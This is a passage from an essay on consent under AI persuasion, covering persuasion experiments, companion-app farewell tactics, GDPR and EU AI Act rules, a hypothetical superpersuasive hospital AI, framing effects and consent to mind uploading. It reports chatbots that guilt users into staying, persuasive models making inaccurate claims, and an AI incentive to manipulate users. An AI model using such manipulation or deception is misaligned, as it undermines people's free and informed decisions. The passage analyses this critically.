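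Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had earlier tested what makes these systems persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), they had 19 language models discuss political issues with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more effective, and instructing it how to argue made it up to 27 per cent more effective. Tailoring the argument to what the researchers knew about the listener never added more than one percentage point. That result is reassuring about personal data, but the researchers gave the models only demographic details and political opinions, not more private facts such as the date of a funeral.

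The instruction that worked best was to supply facts and evidence, but it made the most persuasive models less accurate. With this instruction, 62 per cent of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 per cent with other instructions. In the conditions that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, about 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 per cent. The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have persuaded people, because one model became no more convincing when the researchers told it to make things up. Persuasiveness depended on how many claims a model made, and making more claims apparently led to more errors.

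Listeners are poor at catching these errors. In the 2026 experiments, participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it told them was false.

If a hospital used such a system to explain an operation, a stream of true and relevant facts would meet the disclosure requirement, but few patients could take in 37 of them in 15 minutes. If a third of the claims were wrong, the patient probably couldn't tell which, so the hospital would have to check them itself.

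### How long the effect lasts

The effects of these conversations faded. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's initial effect remained a month later. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the later experiments again after five to ten months, and 2,782 of them rated the same issues. The AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither kind of persuader had a detectable influence on what they did with it.

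This decay complicates consent, which a person often gives only once. If an operation follows within hours, the surgeon may be relying on an opinion that would mostly have faded within months. Asking again after some months would remove much of the effect, provided the system had not kept talking to the patient in the meantime. Nobody has yet shown whether repeated conversations sustain the effect.

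### Companion apps and the moment of leaving

Other software influences people without arguing for anything. Companion apps offer users a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, and many earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what these apps do when a user says goodbye.

Researchers collected 200 replies to farewells from each of six chatbot apps, using GPT-4o to write the user's side of the conversation. One app, designed for wellbeing, produced no manipulative replies. Across the other five, 37.4 per cent of replies used at least one tactic that the researchers classed as emotional manipulation, ranging from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz. Some replies complained that the user was leaving too soon or suggested that the chatbot would suffer. Others described the chatbot grabbing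 the user by the arm. These tactics appeared after only four exchanges, so they did not depend on a long relationship with the user.

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion they had designed and then send a farewell. People stayed another 16 seconds on average when the companion replied with a friendly goodbye, and 42 seconds when it claimed to need them. The most effective reply mentioned that there was one more thing to say, and people who received it stayed for 98 seconds.

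Curiosity explained much of the effect of the most successful reply, and anger led some people to write back when the chatbot seemed possessive. Enjoyment did not explain the extra time. In three quarters of the conversations that continued, the person said again that they were leaving, so the tactics had delayed most people without changing their minds. However, the researchers had told everyone to say goodbye, so some participants may not have strongly wanted to leave.

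In another experiment, people read one of these exchanges and said how they would react to the company. The possessive messages made them want to quit the app and warn others. The message promising one more thing had neither effect, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that tested its messages by how long users stayed and how many complained would probably keep using that message.

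### From a changed opinion to consent

None of these experiments asked anyone to agree to something irreversible. A person who moves 13 points towards a policy on a scale gives up nothing and permits nobody to do anything. The donations came out of a £1 bonus the researchers had just given participants, and the companion's most effective message took less than a minute and a half of people's time. The dark pattern studies come closer because participants did agree to something, but only to a subscription or privacy settings.

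We can't infer from these figures how many people an AI system could persuade to have brain surgery. People facing a serious decision tend to take longer and consult others, which should weaken the influence of a single conversation. But someone who is ill or frightened may be easier to influence than a paid volunteer discussing housing policy. The persuaders in these experiments were also strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages from people we already know can be unusually effective. An AI companion that someone has confided in for two years might have some of that advantage, but their experiments did not test this.

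Persuasion makes consent defective only if something was wrong with how it worked. The experiments show that whoever asks for consent can get more people to agree without improving the proposal, and that those people often don't notice what influenced them. A high rate of agreement is therefore weak evidence that people understood a proposal or wanted it.

### Consent in data protection law

The most detailed legal rules about clicking "yes" concern personal data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires agreement to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" and expressed through a clear affirmative act (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025, *Can AI be Consentful?*).

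Consent must be an affirmative act, so silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count. It is free only if the person can refuse without suffering for it, and regulators are suspicious when a company makes its service depend on data that the service does not need. Consent is specific if the company asks separately about each purpose, and informed if the person knows at least who wants the data and why. The company must be able to prove all this, and must make consent as easy to withdraw as to give.

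NameDrop's "quick join" button would fail this test on several counts. But the GDPR also lets companies use data on other grounds, such as needing it to carry out a contract, so invalid consent does not always mean that the company had to stop using the data.

The right to withdraw consent suits activities that can stop. Withdrawal does not make what the company has already done unlawful, and Pistilli and Trevelin argue that this arrangement works less well for AI. They imagine an actor who records her voice for a system that reads audiobooks. The same model could later imitate her endorsing a politician, which she neither foresaw nor agreed to. If she then withdraws her consent, her recordings have already shaped the model, and removing their influence may mean retraining it from scratch. Their first objection is that her consent covered only audiobooks. Their second, about withdrawal, is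 harder to answer because no wording in the original agreement would give her back the power to stop.

In January 2022 the French data protection authority fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because their sites let visitors accept cookies with one click but required several to refuse. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, which uses the GDPR's definition of consent. Meta had asked European users either to pay or to let it combine their data for advertising, and the Commission held that this gave them no real choice.

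California's privacy statute defines consent with almost the same four adjectives. Under the statute, accepting general terms of use is not consent, and neither is closing or hovering over a piece of content. It also states that "agreement obtained through use of dark patterns does not constitute consent". A dark pattern is an interface that substantially impairs a user's autonomy or choice. Under the state's regulations, an interface can be a dark pattern even if the company did not intend that effect.

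California law thus treats some manipulation as invalidating consent. Its rule needs no evidence about the individual user, so regulators don't have to distinguish a manipulated click from an identical one made freely. The company also loses the consent of people who would have agreed on a fair page, but it can easily ask them again. In March 2025 the state's privacy agency fined Honda $632,500, partly because its website let people turn on advertising cookies in one step but required two steps to turn them off. According to the University of Chicago Law School, Strahilevitz and his colleagues have since found that the regulations are helping, but that companies exploit gaps in them and invent new designs.

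Elsewhere in the United States, regulators mostly rely on general laws against unfair and deceptive business practices. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a Federal Trade Commission claim that it had enrolled people in its Prime subscription without proper consent and made it hard to cancel. Willison (2026) quotes a statement about companies that advertised a service for listening to people's conversations through their devices. The companies claimed that consumers had opted in by accepting an app's terms, but according to the statement, clicking through mandatory terms is not opt-in consent to anything so invasive.

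### Article 5 of the EU's AI Act

Data protection law governs what companies may do with information about people. The European Union's AI Act, in Article 5, addresses AI systems that change what people decide. Its first prohibition has applied since February 2025 and has four main elements:

1. An AI system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or the effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
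3. The person therefore takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The EU AI Act's ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques may cover the hospital chatbot that learned to approach people in the week after a family death, even though nobody told it to seek out grieving people. In guidelines published in February 2025, which do not bind courts, the European Commission accepts that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it. The Commission also distinguishes manipulation from persuasion that is open and leaves people free to judge for themselves.

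The second element is easier to meet because an effect is enough. If Peter agreed only because he was too distressed to weigh the risks, the chatbot impaired his ability to decide. The third element, like Dougherty's test for deal-breakers, depends on what he would have done otherwise. The hospital's records might show that far fewer people agree a month later, which would be good evidence about the group but weaker evidence about Peter.

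The case would probably fail on the fourth element, significant harm. Under the guidelines, physical, psychological and financial harm all count, and authorities should consider how severe and reversible the harm is and how vulnerable the affected people are. Most volunteers for a heart biopsy are unharmed. If Peter is too, the chatbot may not have violated Article 5, even if his consent was invalid and the biopsy wronged him. The requirement of significant harm makes sense in a law that bans products outright, since without it much ordinary advertising might be illegal. An irreversible procedure with serious risks would meet the requirement much more easily.

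A second prohibition covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability, again if significant harm is likely. It does not require a manipulative technique, but the vulnerability must come from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The guidelines exclude conditions that anybody can experience, such as loneliness, so Peter's grief probably doesn't qualify. An elderly patient like Ruth, still recovering from a stroke, would be more likely to qualify.

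A company that breaks either rule risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Article 5 doesn't specify what happens to the agreement that the company's system obtained, so whether Peter had consented would still depend on the law of his own country.

Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, doubts that the Act will do much about slow influence. The Act recognises that harm can build up over time, but if a chatbot deepened someone's despair over months of conversations that each looked insignificant, it would be difficult to identify the manipulative technique or the decision it influenced. Krook also thinks the Act relies too heavily on telling people that they are talking to a machine. People can become attached to the machine anyway, and he cites growing evidence that such labels may even increase their trust.

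In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about robots. They describe one robot that got people to help it for nearly 30 per cent longer by adapting its script to their cultural background, and another that got people to disclose intimate information by first sharing invented secrets. They suggest that responses to faces, voices and movement may be partly biological, in which case people who know how a robot works might still be unable to resist it. If they are right, disclosure can make this kind of agreement informed but not voluntary.

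### Rules for human-like services

Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be children to take a break. These duties would not prevent a chatbot from pleading with an adult to continue a conversation.

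China has gone further, with rules on human-like AI services that took effect on 15 July 2026, according to the South China Morning Post. The internet regulator's December 2025 draft required a reminder after two hours of continuous use. It also required providers of emotional companionship to offer an easy way to exit, not to obstruct users who wanted to leave, and to stop the service promptly when a user asked by pressing a button or typing certain words. Under such a rule, PolyBuzz could not object when a user said goodbye, and the user would not have to prove that the objection had manipulated or harmed him.

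## When the one asking is far more capable than the one deciding

The AI systems in the persuasion experiments moved people's opinions by several points on a scale. A far more capable system might get almost anyone to agree to almost anything, perhaps without lying.

Suppose Clara has lung cancer. Surgery gives her a better chance than radiation of living another five years, but unlike radiation, it could kill her within days. The right treatment for her depends on how she weighs the coming months against the later years. Her hospital uses an AI system that is much better than any doctor at predicting and influencing what patients say. The system recommends surgery and asks for Clara's consent, and she gives it.

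### A yes the system could always get

If an ordinary doctor had asked, Clara's answer would have been evidence about whether surgery suited her, because people are more likely to agree to what suits them. The more easily the asker can get a yes whether or not surgery suits her, the weaker this evidence becomes.

Suppose surgery is as likely to suit Clara as not. Let *a* be the probability that she says yes if it suits her, and *b* the probability that she says yes if it doesn't. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, then gives *a* / (*a* + *b*) as the probability that surgery suits her once she has said yes.

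| Who asks | Yes if surgery suits her (*a*) | Yes if it doesn't (*b*) | Probability that it suits her, given a yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary doctor | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| The AI system | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.505 |

A yes to the doctor raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.8, while a yes to the system barely changes it. A refusal to the system would lower the probability to one third, but the system receives only three refusals in every hundred requests.

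Suspicion of the system does some of the same damage. Suppose Clara's family think there is an even chance that the system persuaded her no harder than a doctor would. Averaging the two rows gives yes-rates of 0.89 and 0.58, so her yes raises the probability only to about 0.61. The system's ability to persuade makes her answer less informative even if the system never used that ability, unless somebody can show that it didn't.

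Like the chatbot that learned to approach bereaved people, a system could come to persuade people this way without anyone intending it. In *User maximization*, Yudkowsky considers an AI told to maximise the probability that it carries out its user's instructions. If it can affect those instructions, it has a reason to get the user to give it easier ones. He argues in *User manipulation* that any goal whose achievement involves users creates this kind of incentive by default.

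None of this yet shows that Clara's consent is invalid, because consent is an exercise of authority as well as evidence. As Bolinger argues, it can make an operation permissible even when the patient has misjudged what she wants. Even a completely uninformative yes can be valid. If a woman would lend her sister the car on any day, convenient or not, her agreement is no evidence that today is convenient, but her sister may still take the car.

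However, the woman would refuse if she cared less about her sister. Clara's answer to the system hardly depends on her priorities, since the system would probably have got the same answer from a patient with the opposite ones. It is hard to see how Clara is exercising her authority if almost nothing about her could have changed the result.

If the system only helped patients see their own reasons, those whom surgery doesn't suit would refuse more often. It persuades 96 per cent of them, so it must be doing something else. The uninformative yes doesn't invalidate consent by itself, but it is good evidence of the kind of control that Bromwich and Millum think invalidates it.

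### Choosing the answer by choosing the words

Suppose the system tells Clara only the truth and can predict her reply to every truthful wording of the question. If some wordings would lead her to agree and others to refuse, the system decides her answer by choosing the wording.

The classic evidence that wording matters this much comes from McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982). In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, they asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some people read how many patients would live, and others read how many would die. The underlying figures were the same:

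| Out of 100 patients | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Alive after treatment | 90 | 100 |
| Alive after one year | 68 | 77 |
| Alive after five years | 34 | 22 |

Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, report that 18 per cent of the 247 people who read the survival figures chose radiation, compared with 44 per cent of the 336 who read the mortality figures. Experienced physicians were no less affected than patients. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that cutting the immediate risk of death from 10 per cent to zero seems a bigger improvement than raising survival from 90 to 100 per cent.

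In Tversky and Kahneman's figures, describing outcomes in terms of survivors instead of deaths raises the share choosing surgery from 56 to 82 per cent. *Numbers do not add up!* (Macchi and Zulato, 2021) gives a smaller difference for the original study, from 58 to 75 per cent. Tversky and Kahneman's figures cover only about half of the participants, which may explain the discrepancy.

An asker that could choose from many wordings for each patient might do better still. To take another invented example, suppose a reluctant patient has a 30 per cent chance of agreeing to each of ten wordings, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would work is then about 97 per cent. Real people's answers are more consistent across wordings, so the true figure would be lower.

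Macchi and Zulato also give a reason to doubt what the 1982 result means. When they repeated the experiment with 150 Italian students, 81.3 per cent chose surgery after reading about survival and 20 per cent after reading about deaths, an even larger effect than in 1982. But several students complained about the arithmetic. The mortality version listed 10 deaths during surgery, 32 by the end of the first year and 66 by the end of five years. Each number includes the one before, but some students added them up and got 108 deaths among 100 patients.

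In a further experiment, Macchi and Zulato gave some participants a clearer version of the mortality figures, with 10 deaths during treatment, "22 more" within a year and "34 more" within five years. Surgery was then the choice of 73.3 per cent of people who read about survival and 71.1 per cent of those who read about deaths. Much of the famous effect may therefore have come from people misunderstanding the original mortality figures.

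If so, patients who understand both versions correctly are harder to steer than the 1982 figures suggest. But a system that knew how people misread a true set of numbers could still mislead Clara by showing her those numbers, much as the seller of the tenanted farms misled his buyer with a true statement.

### Whether the wording can invalidate consent

In a pure framing effect, a patient misunderstands nothing but still answers differently when the same facts are described in another way. Hanna (2011), in *Consent and the Problem of Framing Effects*, thinks this puts her consent in doubt. If Clara agrees when told how many patients survive, but would have refused if told how many die, there seems to be as much reason to say she kept her right as to say she waived it. He finds it hard to believe that permission could depend on "something as trivial as how the question is asked".

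*Frames, Choice-Reversal, and Consent* replies that a tendency to reverse one's choice in this way does not by itself invalidate consent. *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* agrees, pointing out that people often consent for trivial reasons. A diner may order the salad special only because the waiter didn't mention the steak, but the waiter shouldn't refuse to bring the salad for that reason.

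The reply works for accidents like the waiter's. It is less convincing if he knew she would have ordered the steak and didn't mention it because he wanted to get rid of the salad. Hanna's problem is that a trivial influence changed the answer, whereas Clara's is that somebody chose the influence because it would change the answer.

A defender of the system can reply that predicting someone's answer is different from trying to bring it about. A man married for forty years may know that his wife will say yes to a week in Venice, but the decision is still hers. Carlsmith, in *Being nicer than Clippy*, imagines a clever, law-abiding group of people who love paperclips and gradually come to own most of the world through fair and fully informed trades. One commenter objects that if the outcome was predictable and other groups don't agree with it, the trades look like coercion. But predictability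 doesn't make a trade coercive. Outsiders may have a complaint about the overall result, but that doesn't mean the people who traded never consented.

This answer works for the system only if its predictions don't affect its choice of words. The husband would have asked his wife about Venice the same way if he had expected her to refuse. If the system mentioned the 90 survivors because it predicted that Clara would balk at the 10 deaths, then it would have used different words had it predicted a different reply.

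*Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* defends even deliberate framing. It argues that since a doctor has to use some wording, she should choose wording that steers the patient towards what is best for him. On this view, Noggle's example of the crowded train shows only that people shouldn't bump others in harmful ways.

A doctor can use a wording without choosing it for its effect on the patient's answer. The hospital could settle the wording before Clara arrives, toss a coin between two versions, or use the version that earlier patients understood best. The system would still foresee her answer, but would not have selected that answer. Someone other than the system should make the rule for choosing the wording, since a system that could predict every rule's results might favour the one that produced the most agreement.

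*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) discusses a similar problem in AI design, using the example of an agent that learns what its goal should be by asking one of two parents. The mother's answer is the correct one, but the father is closer, so an ordinary agent asks him and does well by the wrong standard. The paper calls a learning process "uninfluenceable" if background facts about the world determine what the agent learns, whatever the agent does. Clara's answer would be more clearly her own if facts about her determined it in a similar way.

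Chwang, in *Consent's Been Framed*, proposes a standard close to this. He argues that if ignorance can invalidate a patient's consent, framing can too, so doctors should try to ensure that she would agree under any equivalent wording. Patients given both figures may still cling to whichever they hear first, and if a pie chart replaces the words, its colours could sway them. He suggests explaining framing effects to patients, or asking them to list the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment, which eliminated the effect in one study he cites. *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* is much more sceptical that either kind of remedy would work.

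It is normally hard to know how a patient would have responded to words she never heard. A system that could predict Clara's replies could estimate this, and the hospital could require it to tell her, "You would probably have refused if I had started with the deaths." She could then think about why, but she would have to trust the system to report its predictions honestly.

### Doctors, trustees and parents

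Doctors, trustees and parents also know more than the people who depend on them, and nobody concludes that a patient can never consent to what her doctor suggests. One difference from Clara's case is that doctors, trustees and parents owe duties of loyalty. Chwang discusses Steven Joffe and Robert Truog's view that patients need information because a doctor has a fiduciary role, meaning he must act in the patient's interests rather than his own. A bicycle seller has no such role, so a customer's purchase can be valid even if she doesn't know how often cyclists suffer serious injuries. Chwang tentatively suggests that doctors and sellers differ because the stakes are higher in medicine and patients have difficulty finding and judging medical information. Both reasons apply at least as strongly to Clara and the system.

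Trust law is especially strict about self-interest. In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. The landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took the new lease himself. The Lord Chancellor made him hand over the lease and its profits, even though the child could not have obtained it. English courts also let beneficiaries who did not give fully informed consent cancel a trustee's purchase of trust property, even if he paid a fair price. The beneficiaries do not have to prove that he took advantage of them, which would be difficult when he knows most of the facts. Under a similar rule, a hospital that earned more from surgery than from radiation could not leave its own system to obtain Clara's consent.

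Loyalty improves the proposals people receive, but it doesn't make their answers more informative. Suppose the system is so loyal and skilled that when it recommends surgery, surgery suits the patient 95 per cent of the time. Given the yes-rates in the table, Clara's agreement raises the probability that surgery suits her from 0.95 to only about 0.951. She will probably get the right treatment, but the reason to think so is the system's record rather than anything she said.

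A loyal asker can still choose the answer. Parents who want a small child to leave the house may ask whether she would like the red shoes or the blue ones, knowing that the question will distract her from whether to go at all. This is harmless because they have the authority to decide that she is going. Clara is a competent adult, so a system that treated her this way for her own good would be making a decision that belonged to her. To protect her consent, its loyalty would have to include helping her decide for herself as well as looking after her health.

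Duties also need somebody to enforce them. Another doctor can review a surgeon's advice, and a court can examine a trustee's accounts. If nobody else can follow the system's reasoning, it may breach its duties without anyone noticing. Clara may still choose to trust an expert she doesn't understand, but she needs a reason other than the expert's ability to persuade her.

### Safeguards

An independent doctor could explain both treatments to Clara in his own words. He wouldn't know which phrases would make her agree, so the system could no longer choose her answer by choosing the wording. His opinion would also be evidence of whether surgery suits her. If he approves surgery for 80 per cent of the patients it suits and 20 per cent of the others, his approval raises the probability that it suits her to about 0.8, even if Clara's own agreement is almost no evidence. This only works if the system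 doesn't select, brief or persuade him. Even then, his approval can't replace hers, and the undue influence cases show that a person can understand good advice and still not be free of someone else's influence.

Another possibility is to have a second AI system argue for radiation. When one mentions the 90 survivors, the other can mention the 10 deaths. If they are equally skilled, their influence might roughly cancel out, so that Clara's priorities decide and her answer is informative again. But a small difference in skill could decide the outcome, the system that speaks first may have an advantage, and two systems from the same company might both avoid an option the company dislikes. Clara would also have twice as much to take in. Limiting both systems to the length and pace of human speech should help, since those limits removed the AI systems' lead over coached debaters in the persuasion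 experiments.

Waiting helps mainly because the effects of AI persuasion tend to fade, so an answer Clara gave after a long break from the system would reveal more about her. But a system that expected the delay could choose arguments with lasting effects. Waiting also doesn't correct for the original wording unless somebody else asks the question again in different words. If Clara then refused, that would show her first answer had been unstable. She may not have months to wait, but people considering an elective procedure often do.

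Small, reversible steps let a person learn from experience rather than from the asker. A patient can't try part of a lung operation, but one with chronic pain can often test a temporary nerve stimulator before a surgeon implants a permanent one. It matters less if her consent to the trial was uninformative, because she will decide whether to keep or remove the device based on how it felt. But a capable asker could choose the order of the steps as carefully as it chooses its words, so that a patient accepts each one and ends up with something she would have refused if asked directly. A step might also change what she wants. She would be safer if she saw the whole sequence at the start and wrote down what would make her stop.

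Finally, Clara could refuse certain procedures in advance. Before ever speaking to the system, she could declare that if she later says yes to it, nobody may treat that as permission. This deals with both problems, because the system had no chance to persuade her or choose her words before she made the declaration. But it is hard to say how she could change her mind. If she can cancel the refusal just by saying so, the system can persuade her to cancel it. If she can't, her past decision overrides the present wishes of a competent adult. English law avoids this conflict because an advance refusal of treatment takes effect only after the patient has lost capacity, and she can withdraw it before then.

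Clara might instead let herself cancel the refusal only after spending a month without contact with the system and talking to a friend she named beforehand. If the procedure is optional, refusing it by mistake would usually just delay it, but she might not be able to undo a mistaken yes. If she had a growing tumour, the delay could also do irreversible harm.

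## Consent to having one's mind uploaded

Clara's doctors could tell her how many patients survive lung surgery. Nobody can give a survival rate for uploading, a hypothetical procedure that would scan a brain and run a working copy of the mind on a computer. Suppose a company offers to upload Irene, who has about two years to live. Even if the company has an honest doctor make the offer instead of a highly persuasive AI, the doctor doesn't know whether Irene would survive.

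### Three ways to upload a mind

*Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes three main methods. Destructive uploading takes the brain apart to record its structure. Gradual uploading replaces the brain piece by piece, perhaps with tiny devices that each learn to imitate one neuron and then take its place. Non-destructive uploading scans the brain and leaves it intact, so the person and the running model, or upload, both exist afterwards.

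The neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth gives the most detailed account of the destructive method. Hayworth (2010), in *Killed by bad philosophy*, imagines a woman having the procedure in 2110:

1. Surgeons anaesthetise her and pump chemicals through her blood vessels that fix the proteins and fats in her cells in place.
2. They stain the tissue with heavy metals, replace all the water in her brain with plastic resin, and harden the resin in an oven at 60°C.
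3. Machines cut the brain into strips a tenth of a millimetre thick. Electron microscopes image the surface of each strip, and an ion beam strips away the top five nanometres to expose the next layer.
4. A computer maps the connections between her neurons, estimates how strong each one is, and runs a simulation linked to a robot body.

In April 2025 the MICrONS project, an American collaboration, published a map of about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. That is less than a millionth of the volume of a human brain. As of October 2026, nobody has shown a working emulation of a whole mouse brain, let alone a person's.

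### Would Irene survive?

Chalmers splits this into two questions, whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be Irene.

Chalmers thinks consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, though some philosophers think only living tissue can be conscious. He asks us to imagine replacing someone's neurons one at a time with devices that behave in exactly the same way, which assumes that a computer can reproduce what a neuron does. The person would go on talking and acting as before. If her consciousness vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron would have switched it off. If it faded, she would be badly wrong about her own experience while behaving normally. Chalmers finds both unlikely, so he concludes that she would stay conscious throughout.

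Hayworth describes stroke patients who lose awareness of everything on their left and often don't notice, so people can be badly wrong about their own experience. But doctors can detect that loss from the patients' behavior, while Chalmers's partly uploaded person would show no sign of any loss.

Even a conscious upload might not be Irene. Chalmers argues both for and against the view that a person survives uploading. The pessimistic argument begins with non-destructive uploading. If Dave walks out of the scanner while a digital Dave starts up next door, it seems natural to call the man who walked out Dave. It is then hard to see why destroying that man would turn the program into Dave. Chalmers thinks the optimist's best reply is that the scan splits one person in two, so that Dave survives as both.

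The optimist's argument that a person can survive uploading begins with a gradual case. Suppose engineers replace one per cent of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. No single replacement seems to kill him, so he apparently survives the whole process. He should also survive if they do it over hours, or seconds, and it isn't obvious why doing it all at once would be different. The pessimist's best reply is that the stages in between matter. A ship whose owners replace its planks one by one remains the same ship, but a duplicate built from scratch is arguably a different one.

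Chalmers leans towards optimism but says that he would hesitate before destructive uploading. He is reasonably confident that people would survive the gradual kind.

Hayworth has no such hesitation. He thinks people are who they are because of the memories, skills and habits of perception stored in their brain's wiring, which a good enough scan would copy. He thinks very little of what anyone experiences at a given moment is unique to that person. He compares people who reject uploading to a man who refuses surgery for an aneurysm because it would stop all activity in his brain for up to an hour. Surgeons do perform that operation, and patients recover. But the operation restarts the same brain, so its success doesn't show that a person can survive without their brain. Hayworth also says that science supplies only facts, and that each of us must decide what to count as our true self. His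 acceptance of uploading therefore depends partly on a choice that Irene might make differently.

The philosopher Susan Schneider argues that a person would not survive uploading, in an extract from her 2019 book *Artificial You* that appeared in Nautilus. Nautilus elsewhere quotes her as calling uploading "suicide". If having Irene's mental pattern were enough to be Irene, then Irene and her upload would both be Irene, despite being in different places and leading different lives. Schneider suggests that survival also requires an unbroken path through space and time, which a scanned copy lacks. She says this would rule out uploading of any kind, but replacing neurons inside Irene's skull doesn't obviously break the path. Her separate worry that microchips might not support consciousness would still apply to that method.

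Professional philosophers are also divided. Chalmers reports a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers on whether a person survives when a machine destroys her and builds an exact duplicate out of new matter. Thirty-eight per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that she survives, and 31 per cent towards the view that she dies. In the 2020 survey, which included a question about uploading itself, about 27 per cent chose survival and 54 per cent death. These results can't settle the question, but they show that the company has no expert consensus to pass on to Irene.

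### An honest consent form

If the company tells Irene "you will survive" or "you will die", it is asserting a disputed theory of what a person is. Ordinary words can also imply an answer. Hayworth writes that after the scan "our patient" opens her new robotic eyes, which assumes that the patient is still there, while calling the upload "a copy" suggests that she isn't. A company also has a financial reason to be optimistic. Schneider remarks that a fictional seller of such a procedure would have signed up few customers if he had admitted that they would not become immortal.

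A more neutral form might read:

1. We will anaesthetise you, preserve your brain with chemicals, cut it up and scan it. This will destroy your brain, and you cannot change your mind once we begin.
2. We will use the scan to run a computer model of your brain. We intend it to have your memories and character, and we attach the results of our tests on earlier models.
3. If the model works, it will probably say that it is conscious and that it is you. It would probably say so whether or not this was true.
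4. Informed people disagree about whether such a model is conscious, and no known test can settle the matter.
5. They also disagree about whether you would survive. Some think that you would wake up as the model. Others think that you would die, and that the model would be somebody new or nobody at all.
6. If you refuse, we expect you to live for about two years.

Hayworth would probably object to the fifth paragraph, because a surgeon about to cool a patient's brain until it is inactive doesn't have to warn him that his soul may leave. But that surgeon can point to hundreds of people who recovered. The company has no comparable evidence, because an upload would probably say "I survived" whether or not it was true. Chalmers predicts that most people will come to believe in uploading once their uploaded friends and relatives behave normally. The company should not use that belief as a substitute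 for evidence.

Whether signing this form is enough depends on what the signer believes and wants. Suppose Irene thinks she has an even chance of surviving and prefers that chance to two more years of life. She knows she may die and accepts the risk as a patient accepts the risks of heart surgery, so her consent is valid on almost any account. The same is true of Victor's consent if he expects to die but wants the upload to finish his book.

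Hugo is the difficult case. He agrees with Hayworth, dismisses the fifth paragraph as superstition and signs, fully confident that he will wake up. If he is wrong, nobody could ever find out. His consent would still be valid on Millum and Bromwich's account, because he knew what the company would do to his brain and the company hid nothing. On Dougherty's 2013 account it seems invalid, because Hugo never intended to permit anything that would end his life. If it is invalid, the company would have killed him without permission.

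The company can largely avoid this problem by also asking Hugo whether he agrees to the procedure even if it turns out that he does not survive. If he says yes, his permission doesn't depend on his theory being right. If he says no, the company should not upload him, because it can't promise him the only outcome he has agreed to.

Even if the answer to that question is yes, consent might not protect the company in law. English courts don't accept consent as a defence to murder, so a surgeon who destroyed a living patient's brain could face a murder charge however carefully the patient had decided.

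Gradual uploading would let a patient consent in stages. If surgeons replaced one per cent of her brain each month, they could ask her every time whether to continue, and she could stop if she disliked the headaches or the cost. But if her consciousness were fading, the replacements would still make her say that she felt fine, so her monthly agreement would not show that her consciousness was intact.

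### Choosing a life she can't imagine

Even if Irene knew that she would survive, she wouldn't know what it was like to be an upload or what she would care about as one. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in 2014 that transformative experiences like this defeat the usual way of making a rational choice. *Transformative experience and the principle of informed consent in medicine* (Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon, 2023) sets out her argument in terms of expected utility. To calculate an option's expected utility, a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. A rational person chooses an option with the highest expected utility available.

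Irene can't do this calculation if she can't put a value on life as an upload. Someone who has never been skydiving has a similar difficulty, but she can ask whether she usually enjoys trying new things. Irene can't rely on the answer to that question, because uploading may also change what she values. She now loves the feel of a cello against her body. An upload might find music dull without a body, or lose interest in cellos and love something Irene can't yet conceive of.

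Richard Pettigrew replies to this argument in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He treats Irene's ignorance of her future values like any other uncertainty, assigning probabilities based on evidence such as reports from people who have already made the change. He then weights her present and future values and combines them.

A simplified example with invented numbers illustrates this. On a scale from 0 to 100, Irene now values life as an upload at 25 and two more years at home at 40. She thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that she would come to value life as an upload at 80, and a 25 per cent chance that she would value it at 20, so its expected future value is 65. If her present and future values count equally, uploading scores 45, which is more than the 40 for staying at home. If her present values get 70 per cent of the weight, uploading scores 37, and she should refuse.

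Pettigrew's method shows that a choice can be rational even if the person can't imagine the result. But Irene still has to choose the weights, and that depends on whether she would survive the upload, because if the upload would be somebody else, its values are not her future values. And the reports of earlier uploads are evidence about what life as an upload feels like only if those uploads feel anything.

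Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon go further than Paul's point about rational choice and claim that the principle of informed consent is "unequal to the task" of guiding clinicians through such decisions. In one of their cases, based on real surgical patients, surgeons removed a cancer from a 55-year-old's mouth and rebuilt the area with skin from the forearm. The surgeons had explained in depth how this would affect eating and speaking. Six months later the patient felt disappointed and resentful in a way that was hard to put into words, but didn't dispute having been told what to expect.

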